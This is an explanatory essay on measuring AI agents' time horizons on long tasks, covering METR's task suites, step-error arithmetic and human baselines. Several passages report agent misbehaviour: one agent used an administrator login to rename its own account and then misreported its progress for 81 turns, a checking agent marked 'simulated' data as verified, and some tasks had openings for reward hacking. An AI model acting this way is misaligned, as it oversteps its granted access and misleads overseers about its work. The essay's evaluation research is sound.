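# Evaluating AI agents on long tasks before release

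## What task length measures that single-answer accuracy does not

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to complete a task over many steps. The model alone only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the model submits its work or runs out of budget. Evaluators test agents on a task suite, which is a collection of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. Pre-release evaluation is testing that takes place before a developer makes a model available outside the company.

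The results bear on safety. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many developers of the most capable models have committed to letting measured capabilities determine which precautions they take. These capabilities include developing weapons without human help and replicating outside human control. Such projects have many stages, and a model that can answer questions about each stage may still be unable to complete the whole project. Whoever decides on release therefore needs to know how large a task the system can finish without human intervention, and how often it succeeds. Most of these researchers work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research organisation. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists among its aims finding better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control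 and understanding how benchmark scores relate to real-world ability.

### Questions and tasks

In a question-and-answer test, a wrong answer to one question does not affect the next, and the score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Such tests are cheap and quick to run, and for years they worked well enough. Kwa and colleagues object that the questions are often artificial, and that test builders often choose them because current models get them wrong. The tests also saturate, which means they soon have too few hard questions left to tell strong models apart. No single test of this kind usefully compares GPT-2, from 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025.

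The paper's task suite ranges from single-answer questions to long tasks. In the shortest example, a person needs three seconds to pick out which of four file names is a shell script. The longest example takes eight hours. The agent gets a Python program that simulates financial trades and must make it run about thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, while keeping everything the program did before working. To do this, the agent has to answer hundreds of small questions that nobody has written down. A poor early decision about how to arrange the data affects everything built on it, and the agent has to notice the mistake and go back.

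*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Instead, it used its administrator's login to the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner" and sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Checking for a reply is sensible if the right person has the message, so a marker who scored those turns one at a time might find little to fault.

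Wang and colleagues then examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The median run was 18% complete when the error that led to its failure entered. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. These findings warrant some caution because a language model did the annotating. Humans had already labeled the decisive error in 88 of the runs, and the model's choice fell within one step of theirs in 59% of those. The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch their errors and go on to succeed.

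There is some evidence that models have become better at repairing their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause and found that a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting too early, though the tasks it failed were harder. A test of separate questions could not have detected this improvement, because it gives the model no earlier mistakes to repair.

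### The arithmetic of many steps

Even without repair, length changes what an accuracy figure means. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened before it, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*^*n*. To find the length that a system finishes with some chosen probability *s*, set *p*^*n* = *s* and take logarithms:

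*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula under the explicit assumptions that accuracy stays constant from step to step, the steps are independent, and the model never corrects itself.

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 |
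| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,931 |

Between the second and third rows, per-step accuracy rises by 0.9 percentage points, and the task length the agent finishes half the time grows tenfold. This happens because errors fall from one step in 100 to one in 1,000, and that length is very nearly 0.69 divided by the error rate.

On an ordinary test of 100 questions, each as hard as one step, the 99% system has a 37% chance of full marks and the 99.9% system has a 90% chance. In about one sitting out of three, both get everything right and the test cannot separate them. A tester could use many more questions, but near the top of the scale, differences in accuracy too small for most tests to detect correspond to very large differences in the length of task a system can complete.

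Sinha and colleagues tested for this effect by making each step as easy as they could. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, dropped below a 50% chance of an error-free run within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even when both started near-perfect. The researchers also asked reasoning models from 2025 to handle many words in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy or better, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

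In the same experiment, accuracy per step fell as the run went on, contrary to the formula's assumption that it stays constant. When the experimenters planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, and larger models were no more resistant. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. A real agent may also do better than the formula predicts, by finding an error and fixing it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers, treats independent compounding as a useful null model and not as a confirmed law, which seems right. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a human. Ord has since dropped the idea, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates at different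 lengths cannot alone show whether the rate is constant. The tests of independence come later, with the method for turning passes and failures into a time horizon.

### Human time, running time, steps and tokens

Unlike the running-total task, most work has no definite number of steps. Kwa and colleagues saw GPT-4o write a script by issuing a separate command for every line, while o1-preview edited files without trouble. If length were measured in commands, the same job would count as longer for GPT-4o.

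METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which evaluators predict it will succeed at a given rate, which is 50% unless they state otherwise. They base this prediction on a curve fitted to the agent's passes and failures on tasks of many lengths. They expect an agent with a two-hour horizon to complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The skilled person is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who already knows the project.

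A success rate of half is an average over tasks of a given length. Actual tasks of the same length differ in how likely an agent is to complete them, whereas the step arithmetic assigns them all the same probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on around a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest. Knowing the horizon is not enough to tell which group a new two-hour task belongs to.

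The horizon is the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate, according to METR's (2026) note on the limits of the measure. It is commonly misread as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and can often write code in one go, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. The horizon also doesn't show which tasks a manager can safely hand over. Some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences or the result is hard to check.

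Running time, steps and tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) measure what happened in one attempt. They matter for planning and cost, and evaluators normally cap an attempt with a token budget, the most text the agent may read and write. But they can be misleading measures of how demanding a task is. Wang and colleagues point out that a task that needs twenty operations can take eighty if the agent keeps failing and trying again. The task's required length is still twenty. Treating the longest logs as proof of the longest work would give the most credit to the agents that struggled most. The agent that waited for Alex Turner took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the damage.

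Token counts can also cause confusion about task length. Chen and colleagues distinguish the length of a task from a model's context window, which is the amount of text it can attend to at once, and from a system's memory, which is whether information stays available from one step or session to the next. These vary independently. A scaffold that keeps summarising earlier work can let a model with a short context window work through a long task, though the summaries may omit a detail that matters. A simulated vending-machine business that researchers use as a test can run past 20 million tokens, although each decision in it is simple.

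METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task, because a thousand people or a thousand copies of a model could each take one problem and finish within the hour. It treats a search for scattered facts in ten million words the same way. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix brings up new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

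The arithmetic assumed independent steps only in the sense that a success at step 40 doesn't change the chance of a slip at step 41. Step 41 may still need the result of step 40. METR's condition is about whether the later parts of the work need the earlier ones at all. A model that solves 99.9% of one-hour problems has a 37% chance of getting all 1,000 right. That would be impressive reliability at one-hour work, but it wouldn't show whether the model could complete a single project that takes a person 1,000 hours, or about six months of working time. The horizon doesn't measure how much work a model can do in total. If a harmful project does split into one-hour pieces, many copies of a model with a short horizon could get through a lot of it, so an evaluator has to consider volume separately.

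### Whether the horizon is only an error rate on another scale

The step arithmetic also raises an objection to the whole approach. If the horizon, the task length an agent finishes half the time, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, then it adds no information to the error rate, and its dramatic growth comes from the division. As accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, 99.75% and 99.875%, each gain is half the size of the one before, so progress seems to flatten out on a plot of accuracy. Yet the horizon doubles each time, from 69 steps to 138, 277 and 554. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the horizon is an unbounded transformation of a bounded error rate, so it can keep growing without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

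A task horizon that doubles at regular intervals does not by itself show that anything inside the models is speeding up, although many people infer this. Steady proportional cuts in the error rate would produce the same curve.

Whether to measure accuracy or task length depends on what someone wants to do with the system. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers with coding agents. One has to check the code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each stretch. Once the agent is nearly always right, this engineer gains less and less from better models. The other wants to hand over the longest job the agent can finish at a tolerable error rate, and keeps benefiting as models improve. A release decision can resemble either case. If the worry is that a model might reliably help with one fixed dangerous procedure, the relevant measure is its success rate on that procedure,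 and the ability to complete longer tasks elsewhere adds little to the concern. If the worry is how much an agent could do before anyone checks on it, task length is the natural measure.

The horizon is also harder to obtain than the objection implies. Nobody has a per-step error rate for an eight-hour programming job, because nobody can list the steps. Evaluators record whether agents pass or fail whole tasks, and those results reflect the agent's planning, the errors it carried forward and any repairs it made. A score on separate questions reflects none of these. The conversion from error rate to horizon works in theory, but in practice evaluators would have to calculate the error rate from the horizon.

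Human time is also an imperfect scale for how difficult tasks are for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time is multiplied by a given factor. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. On one set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should reflect the hours it takes, and a model's success rate. The METR note on limits mentions this result but does not explain it.

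One unit of time may not cover every kind of difficulty. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* doubts that a common measure of time could sensibly describe digging a canal across Mexico by hand, factoring an enormous number, and persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine. METR's results give this doubt some support, even among ordinary computer tasks. When its researchers applied the same method to tasks that require viewing and operating a screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and research tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. A two-hour horizon on software tasks therefore describes performance on those tasks, and how far it applies to other work depends on which tasks the evaluators put in the suite.

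## Choosing and building tasks that take hours to weeks

Nguyen and Fithian describe each task in METR's suites as having three parts: written instructions, a place to submit the solution, and a scorer, which is code that decides whether the solution passes. People and agents work from the same setup. The three parts are fairly easy to produce for a ten-minute task but hard to produce for a week-long one, mainly because people rarely spend a week on work that code can mark.

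### What a usable long task needs

A long task should be one piece of work. METR's rule about the thousand mathematics problems also excludes a lot of paid work that is long only because it repeats the same task many times, such as clearing a backlog of insurance claims.

The task should also contain everything needed to finish it, so that a skilled newcomer has a fair chance. METR notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with an existing code base, and it leaves these out of its tasks. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. If that ratio held for a task that takes an outsider eight hours, an insider would need 27 to 96 minutes.

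An agent should not be able to pass a long task by guessing. The three-second question about file names offers four choices, so a model that guesses gets it right a quarter of the time. A long task with the same flaw would be useless, since an agent that had done nothing would sometimes get credit for eight hours of work. It is safer to ask for something the agent can produce only by doing the work, such as a program that runs or a number nobody would guess. This rules out most decisions. A research manager may spend a week finding out whether to drop a project, but the answer is yes or no, so a guess would be right half the time.

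A task's solution should not be in the model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming agents, takes its tasks from large open-source projects such as Django and Matplotlib. The problems are real, but the fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Chen and colleagues cite research in which a substantial share of the reported successes on SWE-bench came from weak tests or leaked training data. METR has private tasks, and when it tests open-source models on them, it uses only hosting companies that can guarantee that they won't keep the data. However, outsiders cannot inspect private tasks for faults. Keeping tasks private also steers designers away from the best-documented work and towards jobs they have to invent.

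Requiring automatic scoring probably excludes more real work than any of these. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why longer tasks are harder to score automatically. A one-minute programming task might be writing a ten-line function, which either works or doesn't. A fifteen-minute task might be fixing a simple bug, which is still easy to score. An eight-hour task probably requires a good deal of design taste, and a month-long one probably requires writing code that other people can maintain or talking with whoever wants the software. A program can't easily verify that these things were done well. If evaluators insist on automatic scoring, their tasks will therefore differ more from ordinary work the longer they get.

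METR concentrates on software partly because the work is easy to check, David Rein, a METR researcher, explained in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview. Rein gave two other reasons. The dangers that most concern METR depend on abilities in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, and developers have put much of their effort into the same fields. Rein accepted that testing where developers try hardest overstates what agents can do elsewhere. But Rein argued that if the training methods are general, developers might extend them to other work fairly easily. How far the methods carry over is still an open question.

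Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved over time at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. Testing only on tidy tasks may therefore exaggerate what agents can do at a given time more than it distorts the trend. Even the messiest of these tasks had a result definite enough for code to score, so the comparison doesn't cover work that code can't score.

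### A short, a middling and a long task

One of METR's shortest tasks is to pick the file likely to contain a password from a few file names, one of which is "credentials". People need a few seconds, and there is nothing to explore or build. GPT-2 could not use tools, but a tester can still test it on this task by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, and it gets the answer right.

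One mid-length task, which takes people 56 minutes, is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another. The agent gets the data and example files in the target format, but not the conversion rules. It has to guess the rules from the examples, write the script, run it, see where the output is wrong and revise its guess. The agent may keep a wrong rule for some time if it fits most of the examples. Checking the result is simpler, since a scorer can run the finished script and compare its output with the correct files.

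In one of the eight-hour tasks, the agent has to repair a language model whose embeddings the designer has deliberately put in the wrong order. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model stores for each word or word fragment it can read. The agent isn't told how the designer scrambled the embeddings. It can look for patterns in the data that reveal the correct order, or train the model a little further and study what changes. Both approaches require some understanding of how such models work. The task has no obvious end, because a partly repaired model can usually be improved. Machine-learning engineers need roughly eight hours to do decently well.

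A task can also take a long time because few people know how to do it, but METR prefers to avoid such tasks. Another of its long tasks uses a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and asks for two different inputs with the same fingerprint. This is ideal in some ways, because checking an answer takes an instant and nobody finds one by luck. But much of the difficulty lies in knowing the published attacks on MD5 and seeing which would still work on the modified version. Rein said the task depends more on expertise than on long sequences of actions, whereas the time horizon is supposed to reflect something closer to the number of actions a job requires. Rein also thought METR had only estimated how long the task takes and hadn't timed a person doing it.

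### METR's suites from 2025 to 2026

The suite that Kwa and colleagues used in March 2025 had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench), a set of machine-learning research problems that includes the scrambled embeddings. Each of these counts as eight hours long. The other 66 were "software atomic actions", single steps like the password question that take people between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote these to measure models from before 2023 on the same scale.

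Kwa and colleagues also describe what tasks of each length involve. Tasks under a minute test knowledge that a software engineer would have. Tasks of around ten minutes include the easiest meaningful steps of a real project, such as finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The shortest tasks that somebody might pay for as separate projects take about an hour, and eight-hour tasks produce valuable pieces of software. No task takes between 30 seconds and one minute, and agents' success rates change abruptly across that gap, which suggests that the atomic actions differ from the HCAST tasks in more than length.

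Many of the tasks are also variants of one another. To keep large families of similar tasks from dominating the result, Kwa and colleagues weighted each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine counts as three tasks.

In January 2026 METR replaced this suite with Time Horizon 1.1. All 73 added tasks came from HCAST and passed METR's quality checks after the first suite was assembled.

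| | March 2025 suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more that METR timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| Upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, as a multiple of the estimate | 4.4 | 2.3 |

Adding long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise, as the last row shows. But fewer long tasks had a measured human time than before, so the gain came from tasks whose length people had estimated. METR calculates its uncertainty by resampling task families, tasks and runs, which would not reveal whether those length estimates were consistently too high or too low.

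Changing the tasks also changed the results for models that had stayed the same. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of adding tasks without a rigid selection rule. So horizons from the two suites are not strictly comparable, even though both are in minutes.

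The larger suite was soon nearly saturated too, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results in November on a new generation of tasks, TH2. The longest would take a skilled person about 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. METR also added more open-ended work, including a task in which the agent designs an AI evaluation and METR's researchers judge it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR has given up automatic scoring for this part of its testing so that it no longer leaves out judgment.

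### Other ways to make a task long

RE-Bench problems have no end point, so their designers set a time limit and score whatever exists when it runs out. The limit is eight hours, but somebody with a month could go on improving the same network. To turn an agent's score into a pass or a fail, Kwa and colleagues compared it with the average score of human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours, so some of those human runs necessarily fell below the pass mark. On an HCAST task, a person works towards a target score, and the task's length is the time it takes to reach it. METR's curve treats an eight-hour time limit and an eight-hour completion time as equal.

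MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, has agents rebuild whole programs. Much of the checking is straightforward, because an evaluator can give the original and the copy the same inputs and compare the outputs. Task length is again measured in human time, and a designer can increase it by choosing a bigger program. Rebuilding programs is therefore one of the few ways to set tasks that take weeks without long disputes about whether the result is any good. However, the original program already defines what the software should do, so an agent could do very well at this and still be poor at working out what a customer needs. Popular programs also tend to have public source code, so leaked solutions are again a risk.

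Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, is the simulated vending-machine business with 20-million-token runs. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score depends on how much money it ends up with. The first version runs for months of simulated time and Vending-Bench 2 for a year, though a simulated year does not represent a year of human labour. Money and stock carry over from day to day, so a foolish order in March leaves less money for April. The test mostly measures whether an agent stays sensible over a very long record of its own actions. Evaluators can rank agents by profit, but they can't estimate a time horizon from the results without human completion times and a pass mark.

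Security evaluators build simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, in which an agent starts with limited access and has to move from machine to machine until it reaches an objective the evaluators have chosen. These tasks take many steps, and most steps are possible only after earlier ones have worked, so the step arithmetic, which multiplies the probabilities of success at each step, fits them better than it fits most work. Evaluators can record how far an agent got, which is more informative than recording only that it failed. They can also estimate how long a human expert would need, which gives the range a length in human time. Ranges differ in what they leave out. If a range has no active defenders, for example, an agent isn't penalized for being noisy, and its success is weaker evidence that it would succeed on a monitored network.

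### How a suite goes wrong

A faulty task distorts the results most when it is among the longest in a suite, because there are so few tasks of that length. When METR had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, each accounted for about 7 percentage points of the success rate at those lengths, ignoring the weighting by task family. With 31 such tasks, each accounts for about 3 points.

A faulty task can make an agent's score too low or too high, depending on the fault. Confusing instructions make capable agents fail. A faulty scorer can reject good work or accept bad work. Leaked solutions and reward hacking (getting a passing score by a route the designer did not intend) let agents pass without the ability the task was supposed to test. A task that used to work well can also become misleading when stronger agents are tested, because they may find a shortcut that was too obscure for weaker ones.

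Such faults are common even in tasks that specialists build carefully. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and altered 53 more, together two in five of the tasks behind its 2025 results. Of the altered tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new estimate of human time, and 13 both. METR says the tasks it changed or removed generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or openings for reward hacking. The revised time horizon estimates mostly stayed within the old ranges of uncertainty, so the faults had not ruined the earlier results, though those ranges were wide.

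Some faults in tasks appear only when agents attempt them. METR searches the records of its runs for reward hacking by hand, with keyword searches and with language models, and several people review the suspicious runs. It often has to restart parts of an evaluation, sometimes because a task needs fixing.

At the time of the revision, METR also moved to different software for running evaluations. To check the tasks, it ran the original versions with the same five models on both systems and compared the scores task by task. Only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference, and METR found no systematic pattern in the outliers. This comparison can reveal a task that breaks when the software changes, but not one with misleading instructions, because agents read the same instructions on both systems.

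A chart from the reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian might help find faults of that sort. It plots each task's estimated difficulty for AI against the time people need. An eight-hour task that weak models pass would stand out, as would a five-minute task that every model fails. Neither is necessarily faulty, since some work that takes people all day is easy for a machine, but a reviewer with little time could sensibly start with such tasks.

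To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, an evaluator needs a reasonable number of tasks that the agent fails, and even a suite without faults can run out of them. If the agent passes nearly everything, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data, and the estimate depends heavily on the curve shape the evaluator assumed. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) declined to take the 12 hours literally, although Cotra works at METR. There were far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and the times humans would need for them were more often guesses.

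Choices in the analysis also start to matter more. METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite.

Evaluators can only stay ahead by building tasks for models that do not exist yet, so they have to guess how good those models will be. Suppose the longest tasks in a new suite are eight times as long as the best current horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach the length of those tasks in a year. The suite's useful life is shorter than that, because the horizon estimate becomes unreliable well before the horizon reaches the longest task. The 200-hour tasks in TH2 extend the useful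 life by some amount, but evaluators also need to know how long each task takes a person, and timing someone on a 200-hour task takes five weeks of full-time work.

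## Timing people on the same tasks

A human baseline is a timed attempt at a task by a skilled person. Evaluators use baselines to set each task's length, so a timing error causes an error in the time horizon. If every task in a suite took people twice as long as the evaluator believed, every agent's true horizon would be double the published figure.

### From several attempts to one length

METR pays contractors to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times.

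If three people finish a task in 1, 4 and 16 hours, the ordinary average is 7 hours and the geometric mean is 4 hours, the cube root of 64. If the slowest person had taken 32 hours, the ordinary average would have risen to more than 12 hours, but the geometric mean only to about 5. This matters because each task has so few attempts that one unusually slow person can greatly distort the ordinary average. The geometric mean also suits the later calculation, in which evaluators fit the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, 4 hours is exactly midway between 1 and 16, because it is four times the first and a quarter of the second.

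In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used just over 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the single-step tasks, which last a few seconds, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Nearly half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed and so did not count toward the average times. How to treat those failures is still in dispute.

### Newcomers and insiders

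METR's contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. Someone who already knew the project could skip much of the contractors' work, such as reading the code and trying ideas that colleagues have ruled out. METR therefore thinks its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would take to do equivalent work in their own job.

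The time a newcomer takes still seems to be the better guide to what agents can do. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on issues in METR's own software, which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve as the maintainers did. The agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but their results were consistent with the contractors' times. This makes sense because an agent also starts out knowing nothing about the project.

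People inside a company can easily misread the horizon. At those ratios, an issue that a maintainer fixes in 20 minutes would take a contractor between 1 hour 40 minutes and 6 hours. A maintainer who hears that an agent has a two-hour horizon might expect it to fix the issue nearly every time, but its chance of success could be well under half.

### Tasks without a usable time

When nobody attempts a task, or too few people succeed for METR to trust the average, METR uses an expert's estimate of how long the task takes or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. The checker's time may be too short, because someone who already knows how a task is built can finish it faster than a newcomer.

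In the 2025 paper, researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks, or about one in eight. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of estimated lengths at 29% in Time Horizon 1.1. Among tasks of eight hours or more, which matter most for strong models, 26 of 31 had estimated lengths.

Estimates can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task whose author wrote an easy version and a hard one. METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. At least one of those figures must be wrong, but the standard calculation treats such a guess the same as an average of several timed attempts.

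### The price of a baseline

Hiring more people would help, but it is expensive for long tasks. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than all the baselines in the 2025 paper combined. At the $200 to $350 an hour that METR offered in 2026, the attempts would cost between $640,000 and $1.12 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks or finding the people.

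Even that budget is enough only if every attempt succeeds. If half of them failed, as on the longer tasks in 2025, and failures took as long as successes, getting two usable times per task would take about 6,400 hours and cost $1.28 million to $2.24 million. Two attempts at a single 200-hour task would cost $80,000 to $140,000, and the average of two completion times would still be unreliable.

METR got formal human baselines for only three of the relatively easy-to-verify tasks in its newest generation of tasks, which Kinniment and colleagues presented in November 2026.

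Human baselines are hard to recruit for as well as expensive. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment problems in another METR study, which measured how much AI tools speed up experienced developers. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and they believe this further changed who signed up. Evaluators who need to time people working without AI face the same refusals. The people who still agree may be faster or slower than those who decline, and an evaluator who has timed only one group cannot tell.

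### How timing errors affect horizons and trends

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis treating human times as uncertain. The reanalysis accounted for the small number of attempts per task, the failed attempts, and the tasks where nobody succeeded and METR used an estimate instead. It then calculated how this uncertainty affects the horizons and the doubling time, which is how long the best measured horizon takes to double.

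Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by only 14%, even though many of the times are rough. The effect was probably small because random errors on different tasks partly cancel. An agent looks better than it is when METR overestimates how long a task takes people, and worse when METR underestimates it.

People differ a good deal in how fast they complete the same task, and METR's contractors as a group could differ from typical professionals by a similar amount. That error wouldn't cancel out, because it would shift all the times in the same direction. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error of this size would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of five hours could really be anything from about 2 hours 10 minutes to 11 hours 30 minutes.

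Counting the failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. If a fourth person in the invented example gives up after 20 hours, METR's method ignores this person, and the task's length stays at 4 hours. The fourth person would have needed more than 20 hours to finish, but even if the evaluator enters exactly 20, the geometric mean of the four times is about 6 hours. An agent that passes the task then gets credit for a 6-hour task instead of a 4-hour one.

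How much to correct for failures depends on why people failed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR has generally played down its contractors' success rates because they had little incentive to complete long tasks. If someone quits after 20 hours of real work, we know the task takes them longer than that, whatever their reason for stopping. We learn almost nothing about the task's length from someone who quits after half an hour because the pay isn't worth it. A correction therefore makes most sense for people who worked for a long time before they quit, and a wrong answer submitted early is harder to interpret.

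The same essay argues for comparing agents with the success rate people achieve at each task length, instead of a fixed rate such as 50%. This has some merit. If contractors fail about half of the long tasks, an agent that passes half of them has matched the contractors, even though a 50% success rate sounds unreliable. But the comparison makes the agent look better than it should if the contractors would have finished more tasks with better pay or a job at stake. An employer choosing between an agent and an employee needs to know how often people succeed when they have a reason to finish.

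The doubling time held up much better than the horizons. It moved by less than 10% in every variant that ErnestScribbler tried. This is what one would expect if the errors are similar at all task lengths. Suppose every human time is wrong by the same factor *k*. Each horizon *h* then becomes *kh*, and

log(*kh*) = log(*k*) + log(*h*)

The usual chart plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Every point on it moves up or down by the same distance, so the slope of the line and the doubling time stay the same.

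An error that grows or shrinks with task length changes the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than if the same people had attempted every task. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data, and asked METR to provide it.

Suppose the best horizon rises from 30 minutes to 8 hours in 20 months. That is four doublings, or one every five months. If the people who set the 8-hour times work twice as fast as those who set the 30-minute times, the slower group would have needed 16 hours for the 8-hour tasks. Measured at the slower group's pace, the horizon doubled five times, or once every four months, so the published trend would understate how fast agents are improving.

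Something similar may already have happened on SWE-bench Verified. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The SWE-bench times are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours learning the code. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that this explains at least part of the gap, because leaving out that learning time shortens the estimates most for short tasks.

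If learning the code takes two hours, a newcomer needs 2 hours 10 minutes for a 10-minute fix and 6 hours for a 4-hour fix. An agent that progresses from the small fix to the large one has raised its horizon 24-fold by the SWE-bench rule, which leaves out the learning time, but less than threefold by the newcomer's time. The choice of whose time to count can therefore also change how fast agents appear to improve.

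### Predicting human time from models' results

Evaluators have far more records of models attempting tasks than of people attempting them. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, try to work out the human times from the models' results. They begin with a table of which models passed which tasks and fit a formula from item response theory, a branch of statistics that designers of school exams use to estimate how able pupils are and how hard questions are:

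*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of passing. A task that only the best models pass gets a high *b*, which is calculated without human completion times.

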